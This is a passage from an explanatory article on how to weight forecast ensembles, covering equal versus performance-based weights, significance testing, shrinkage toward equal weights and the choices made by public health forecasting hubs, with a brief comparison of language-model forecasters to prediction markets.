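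The published scores imply that C is about 0.18. An ensemble that gave the market and each of the four models equal weight would give the models a combined weight of 0.8 and score about 0.205.

Inverse-score weights would hardly improve on that, giving the market 0.24 instead of 0.20 and the ensemble a score of about 0.202. Unpredictable outcomes raise all the scores, which makes the market's advantage look smaller than it is. When skill differs widely, the weighting formula therefore needs to respond more strongly to differences in score. Raising the inverse scores to the power of 10, for example, would give the market about 0.7 of the weight and lower the ensemble's score to roughly 0.18.

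The calculation also shows why the best weight for the models was zero. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.92 with the market's, and a forecaster with their score adds nothing once that correlation exceeds about 0.90. With only 144 questions, both the estimate and the small difference between 0.179 and 0.176 are uncertain.

Among the four language models themselves, performance weights had little room to help. Three scored between 0.217 and 0.220, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored worse, at 0.244. When Tao and colleagues supplied results from a different search provider, Claude Sonnet 5 nearly caught up, and the new ranking was unrelated to the old one. Weights based on the original scores would have penalized Claude Sonnet 5 for a weakness that depended partly on the search results.

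### When a weaker forecaster still helps

Alur and colleagues found that a language-model system could improve on a market's forecasts when combined with them, even though the system was less accurate than the market. Their second question set had 322 market questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast at five dates. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. A regression with non-negative weights that sum to one gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67, and the combination scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fit.

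The system's errors were less correlated with the market's than in the other study. The scores imply a correlation of about 0.82, well below the 0.94 at which the system would have been useless. They also imply that equal weights would have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted weights, even though the system and the market clearly differed in accuracy.

On a smaller set of 76 market questions, the system forecast better than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. The regression gave the system 0.87 of the weight, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.00. The combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The difference in accuracy was larger than on the other set, but 76 questions were too few to determine the weight.

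The right weight for a market may also depend on the subject. On standard sports contracts, which made up more than half of the forecasts in Tao and colleagues' data, the language models' scores were within 0.004 of the market's. Nearly all of the market's advantage came from other questions, such as album sales and review scores, where the models often lacked publicly available information. A forecaster could set separate weights for sports and everything else, as the intensive-care study did for each variable, but with 144 questions in total, each group would have few for estimating its weights.

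## Choosing a weighting scheme step by step

Equal weights are the sensible default, and a forecaster should depart from them only with good reason, based on the models' records. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example has 120 days of past forecasts from models A, B and C, with mean squared errors of 90, 100 and 110.

### Step 1: Start from the mean and the median

The mean and the median need no past data, so the forecaster can publish either one from the first day. The forecaster can also compare any weighted ensemble with both. Today the mean is 502 patients and the median is 501.

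The median is somewhat less accurate than the mean on ordinary days. If the models' own errors were normally distributed and all had a variance of 20, the median's expected squared error would be 89.0, compared with 86.7 for the mean. This 2.7% increase is about twice the improvement that optimal weights could give in the example. But a typing error that adds 300 patients to one forecast moves the mean by 100, which adds about 10,000 to that day's squared error. One such error every 12 years would cancel out the mean's advantage.

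### Step 2: Test whether the score differences are real

Models tend to miss badly on the same days, so the forecaster should subtract their scores day by day before averaging. Let $d_t$ be B's squared error minus A's on day t. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, divides the average difference over n days by its standard error:

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/n}}, \qquad V = \gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_{h-1})$$

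Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences k days apart, and h is how many days ahead the models forecast. The covariances matter because one unexpected event can make several forecasts in a row inaccurate. If the result is above 2 or below −2, chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

In the example, A's average lead over B is 10, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 103. If errors are normal and independent from day to day, the lead reaches two standard errors only after about 420 days. A's lead over C is 20 and reaches that threshold after about 150 days. Comparing A with B would take about 1,450 days if the forecaster treated their errors as unrelated instead of pairing the scores.

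After 120 days, A leads B by 1.1 standard errors and C by 1.8. Both leads are real, but the forecaster can't yet distinguish them from chance. If each day's difference also had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation faded geometrically at longer lags, the 420 days would become about 1,270.

With many models, some differences will look real by chance. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a test at the 5% level would flag nine or ten of them on average even if all the models were equally good.

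### Step 3: Check that the rankings persist

A model can perform significantly better than the others in one phase of an epidemic and lose that lead in the next. The forecaster should therefore divide the forecast record into parts and compare the models' rankings across them.

Short parts give only weak evidence. If the 120 days in the example are split in half, A comes first in both halves only about half the time, even though its advantage is permanent. The same model would come first in both halves a third of the time even if all three were equally good. Using more parts, or forecasts for several places, makes the check more informative.

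Model rankings often change over time. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 forecasts of daily cases from an ensemble of up to four teams in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. A model's rank in recent weeks did not reliably predict its rank in later weeks, and they found no obvious way to predict which model would do best in a given phase.

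Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, using a year of forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for five countries. Each week they picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks and combined them, with and without inverse-score weights. Averaged over the countries, most of these ensembles scored about the same as the unweighted median of all the models. For deaths, the selected ensembles did worse more often than they did better. The clearest exception was cases in Poland, where weighted medians helped, but Becker and colleagues found nothing distinctive about the models chosen there and suspect chance.

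In the US, by contrast, weighting did help with deaths. Persistence therefore has to be checked for each target and place.

### Step 4: Measure how far the weights move the forecast

The inverse-score weights in the example give 2.98 effective models out of 3 and put today's forecast 0.3 patients below the mean.

The forecaster should calculate this gap for every day in the record, because it limits how much the weights can matter. If $f_{w,t}$ is the weighted forecast and $f_{m,t}$ the mean, then over any n days

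$$\left|\text{RMSE}_w - \text{RMSE}_m\right| \le \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_t \left(f_{w,t}-f_{m,t}\right)^2}$$

The same holds for the mean absolute error, with the average absolute gap on the right-hand side. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.2 patients and both ensembles have a root mean squared error of about 9.3, so the weights can't change that error by more than about 2% in either direction. The actual improvement is only 0.2%. With a difference this small, the forecaster can keep equal weights and stop here.

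A forecaster who publishes quantiles should also check this gap for the outer ones.

### Step 5: Compare the possible gain with the cost of estimating it

Regression-based weights can change the forecast much more, so step 4 will rarely rule them out. But regression needs 140 days of data to match the mean, and the example has only 120.

The improvement on the training data exaggerates the true gain from optimal weights. Fitting K − 1 free weights to n days lowers the training error by a fraction of about (K − 1)/n by chance alone, and raises the error on new data by about the same fraction. A rough estimate of the fractional gain on new data is therefore the fractional gain on the training data minus 2(K − 1)/n.

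In the example, the regression would typically fit the 120 training days 3.1% better than the mean does. Subtracting 4/120, or 3.3%, turns this gain into a 0.2% loss. With ten models, the forecaster would have to subtract 15%.

### Step 6: Pull the weights toward equality

A forecaster who still wants unequal weights can take part of the step. The simplest way is to blend the estimated weights $\hat w_i$ with equal ones:

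$$w_i = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat w_i$$

With λ = 1 the weights are equal, and with λ = 0 they are the estimated ones. Let G be the amount by which the mean's expected squared error exceeds the optimum, and C the amount that estimation adds to the regression's. The blend then exceeds the optimum by about $\lambda^2 G + (1-\lambda)^2 C$, which is smallest when

$$\lambda = \frac{C}{G+C}$$

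For regression weights in the example, G is 1.21 and C is 171/n:

| Training days | Best λ | Error of the blend | Error of the regression | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.82 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| 120 | 0.54 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| 365 | 0.28 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 86.7 |

At 120 days, the regression alone is worse than the mean, but the blend is slightly better than both. It also beats inverse-score weights, which have an error of 86.3. These figures assume the forecaster knows the best λ. In practice the forecaster has to estimate λ, but this is much easier than estimating a full set of weights.

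Feng and colleagues estimate it from a second period, after the one that set the weights. With $m_t$ as the mean's forecast and $r_t$ as the regression's, minimizing the squared error over that period gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_t (y_t - r_t)(m_t - r_t)}{\sum_t (m_t - r_t)^2}$$

Values of λ below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. At the one-month horizon, the blend of equal and optimal weights predicted stock returns better than the historical average return did for every split of the data, even where equal weights and optimal weights each did worse than that average. Since λ was usually close to 1, the blend's advantage over equal weights must have come from the minority of periods when λ was lower.

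A penalty in the regression can have the same effect. When the weights sum to one, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so penalizing that sum pulls them together. This sum is also 1 divided by the effective number of models, so the penalty directly discourages concentrating weight on a few models. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the weights approach equality as this kind of penalty grows.

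Without the sum-to-one condition, the same penalty pulls every weight toward zero, so the forecaster has to penalize each weight's distance from 1/K instead. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) adapts that approach to forecasts that must add up, such as regional sales forecasts that must sum to the forecast of a company's total sales. The target weights can also be unequal, as in Su and colleagues' method, which bases them on past errors.

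### Adaptive stacking for influenza

In *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, McAndrew and Reich (2019) pulled the model weights toward equality so that they would be usable within a single season. They combined 21 models that forecast the share of US doctor visits due to influenza-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, for the country and ten regions. Each week they re-estimated the weights using only data from the current season.

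The method gives each model credit for every past outcome, equal to its share of the probability that the ensemble gave to that outcome. For example, if two models each have a weight of one half and gave the outcome probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, their credits are roughly 0.75 and 0.25. The average credits become the new weights, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle. A Bayesian prior then adds imaginary observations that favor no model:

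$$w_i = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac1K + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is model i's average credit and ρ is the number of imaginary observations per real one. The influence of a prior normally fades as data accumulate. McAndrew and Reich let theirs grow with the data, because health authorities keep revising the recent counts and the weights should never depend on those counts alone.

They chose ρ = 0.08 because it gave the best scores in the 2010–11 season, which they then left out of the comparison. Equal weights make up only 7% of the formula at that value, but their pull on the final weights is stronger because a model's credit depends on its current weight and the effect builds up as the calculation repeats. The weights could still become quite unequal. In 2017–18, one model's weight rose from 4.8% to 46.2%, which leaves at most 4.4 effective models out of 21.

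With ρ close to zero, nearly all the weight shifted from one model to another during that season, and the ensemble did not beat equal weights in every season. With ρ = 0.20, it still did. Too strong a penalty was therefore safer than too weak a penalty, at least up to ρ = 0.20.

With ρ = 0.08, the adaptive ensemble beat equal weights in all seven test seasons. Its average log score was better by 0.06 to 0.21, so it typically assigned the outcome 6% to 23% more probability. The smallest gain, in 2012–13, had a p-value of 0.04 in one test and 0.21 in another, so it may be due to chance. Weights trained on all earlier seasons and then fixed did about as well overall. They were better early in the season, but the adaptive weights caught up within about ten weeks. McAndrew and Reich suggest that weights trained on earlier seasons, where available, could replace equal weights in the prior.

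Weighting did better in these results than at the later hubs, and the data may explain part of the difference. Teams produced most of these forecasts retrospectively, running one version of a model over every season as if in real time. At a live hub, teams revise their models and miss weeks, so a good past record is a less reliable guide to future accuracy.

A weighted ensemble also succeeded in one live test. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (2019) describes an ensemble of 21 models with weights fitted to past seasons. During 2017–18, this ensemble beat CDC's simple average of all the models submitted to that season's forecasting challenge. However, the two ensembles contained different models, so the weights may not explain all of the difference.

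### Dropping some models and averaging the rest

Pulling every weight toward 1/K keeps poor models in the ensemble. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, proposed the partially egalitarian lasso to avoid this. The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. The method is easiest to apply in two stages. The forecaster first runs an ordinary lasso and drops the models with zero weight:

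$$\min_w \sum_t \left(y_t - \sum_i w_i f_{i,t}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

A second regression on the k remaining models replaces the penalty with $\lambda \sum_i |w_i - 1/k|$, which pulls their weights toward equality.

When Diebold and Shin examined the best solutions in hindsight, most forecasters had a weight of zero and the rest had equal weights. They therefore proposed skipping the regression and, in each period, averaging the small group of models whose plain average has the best record. On the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, this method beat the mean and the median of all forecasters and did about as well as the best individual forecaster in hindsight. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) extends the idea to probability forecasts of inflation and interest rates.

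The weights within a group are equal, but choosing the group still uses past data and can overfit. Twenty forecasters form 6,195 groups of up to four, and on a short record the best group's score will be partly due to luck. In the invented example, the average of A and B has an expected squared error of 87.5, against 86.7 for all three models, so keeping all three is best. Over 120 days, however, a smaller group could easily score better by chance.

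Other results are less favorable to elaborate penalties. *Beating the Simple Average*, an earlier version of Diebold and Shin's work, found simple averages "highly competitive" with weights that a penalty had pulled toward equality. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), a study of stock market volatility, tried both kinds of egalitarian lasso and plain averages of the forecasts, and the plain averages did strikingly well.

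### Capping the largest weight

A cap on the weights limits the harm from one model's failure, whatever method produced the weights. The expected squared error that a deteriorating model adds is proportional to the square of its weight, so the cap of 0.3 that Frutos and colleagues used limits the added error to at most 9% of what it would be if that model had all the weight.

If the cap is below 1/K, the weights can't sum to one. With three models, for example, a cap of 0.3 would limit the total to 0.9. A cap of 0.4 would allow the inverse-score weights in the example but would rule out squaring the inverse scores, which gives model A a weight of 0.403.

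### Step 7: Judge the weights on new data

The forecaster should recreate each past forecast using only what was known on the day it was made. For two-week forecasts, this means leaving out the most recent ones, as Becker and colleagues did, because the outcomes were not yet known. McAndrew and Reich went further and trained their weights on the counts as first published, before revisions. The forecaster should also choose λ, the cap and the training window using data that the final test does not use.

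After a score-weighted ensemble goes into use, the equal-weighted one should keep running alongside it. This takes almost no extra work, gives a daily paired comparison for the test in step 2, and provides a replacement if the weights start to fail.

It also helps to decide in advance how large an improvement would be worth having, since statistical significance does not make a gain more useful to the hospitals. In the example, the half-percent gain from inverse-score weights would reach two standard errors after only about 375 days, because the two forecasts are nearly identical and their scores differ very little from day to day.

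### What public agencies chose

England used equal weights for its official estimates of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Manley, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* that nobody observes R directly, so there are no outcomes against which to score the models. This rules out most of the steps above. The researchers considered giving more weight to models with less uncertain estimates, but rejected this because less uncertain estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

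England's projections of hospital admissions also used equal weights, although such projections can be scored. The group published a combined projection only if it had at least three models. It left a model out only if its fit had a clear error or its projection made no epidemiological sense. Manley, Bayley and colleagues found that one model had a better median relative WIS than the ensemble. But the ensemble's scores varied less than any single model's, and its worst score was better than any model's worst.

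Australia's ensemble gave each team equal weight. Moss and colleagues were advising the government directly and worried that a bad forecast could support a bad decision, so they valued reliability over "any potential (and likely very small) gain in performance" from a more complex scheme. The ensemble was the best or second-best forecast about two thirds of the time, and in the top three 99% of the time.

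CDC's influenza ensemble is still an unweighted median. Because no single weighted ensemble beat it consistently over three seasons, Frutos and colleagues suggest that the median may be the better choice until one does. They mention starting each season with equal weights and adjusting them gradually as an option for future work.

Becker and colleagues similarly advise anyone organizing a new hub to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median. In their data, accuracy improved most as the ensemble grew from two to four models.

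Only some of this is evidence about accuracy. CDC and the European researchers compared weighted and unweighted ensembles. The English and Australian evaluations did not test performance weights, so they show that equal weights worked well but not whether another scheme would have worked better.

### Near-duplicates and poor models

Equal weighting gives a team that submits three versions of one model three times the influence of a team that submits a single model, and it gives a poor model as much influence as a good one. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their data included no near-identical or clearly poor models, so their advice may not hold where such models exist.

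Grouping deals with duplicates. In Australia, a team that submitted several versions of its model had to share one weight among them:

$$w = \frac{1}{N \times M}$$

where N is the number of teams and M the number of versions from that team. With three teams, one of which submits two versions, the weights are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. Adding another version takes nothing away from the other teams.

In the earlier example, models D and E are near-duplicates. Giving D, E and F equal weights produces an expected squared error of 81.1. Treating D and E as one model gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and lowers the error to 79.4, which matches the error under the optimal weights to one decimal place. The forecaster needs to know only that D and E are alike, not their exact correlations.

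Grouping the wrong models does harm, however. A and B have independent errors, and treating them as one model would raise the error from 86.7 to 89.4. Models that use similar methods do not necessarily make similar errors. Becker and colleagues found no clear advantage for ensembles that mixed mechanistic and statistical models over ensembles of a single type. The correlation between models' past errors is a better basis for grouping them than the type of method they use.

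England's modelers tested two ways of grouping models when combining their estimates of R, by the data they used and by their structure. Both gave results very similar to those from equal weights on the two dates that Manley, Park and colleagues examined. But the mix of models could have mattered in September 2021, when models fitted to case counts put R between 0.98 and 1.15, and models fitted to hospital data put it between 0.80 and 0.93. If an ensemble had nine models of the first kind and three of the second, weighting every model equally would give an R of about 1.02, a growing epidemic, while weighting the two groups equally would give about 0.97, a shrinking one.

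Forecasters can deal with poor models by leaving them out of the ensemble. The Australian group met every week to review each model's forecasts before deciding which to include. Moss and colleagues write that they did not select models by performance metrics, but the most common reason for leaving one out was a large, systematic bias in its recent forecasts. Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero, so past performance did, in effect, influence the weights.

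Removing a clearly poor model can work better than giving it less weight. If the variance of C's own error were 200, inverse-score weights would give an expected squared error of 89.5, while dropping C and averaging A and B would give 87.5. C would also be easy to recognize as poor, since its mean squared error in the lead-up record would be about 280, against 90 and 100 for the other two.
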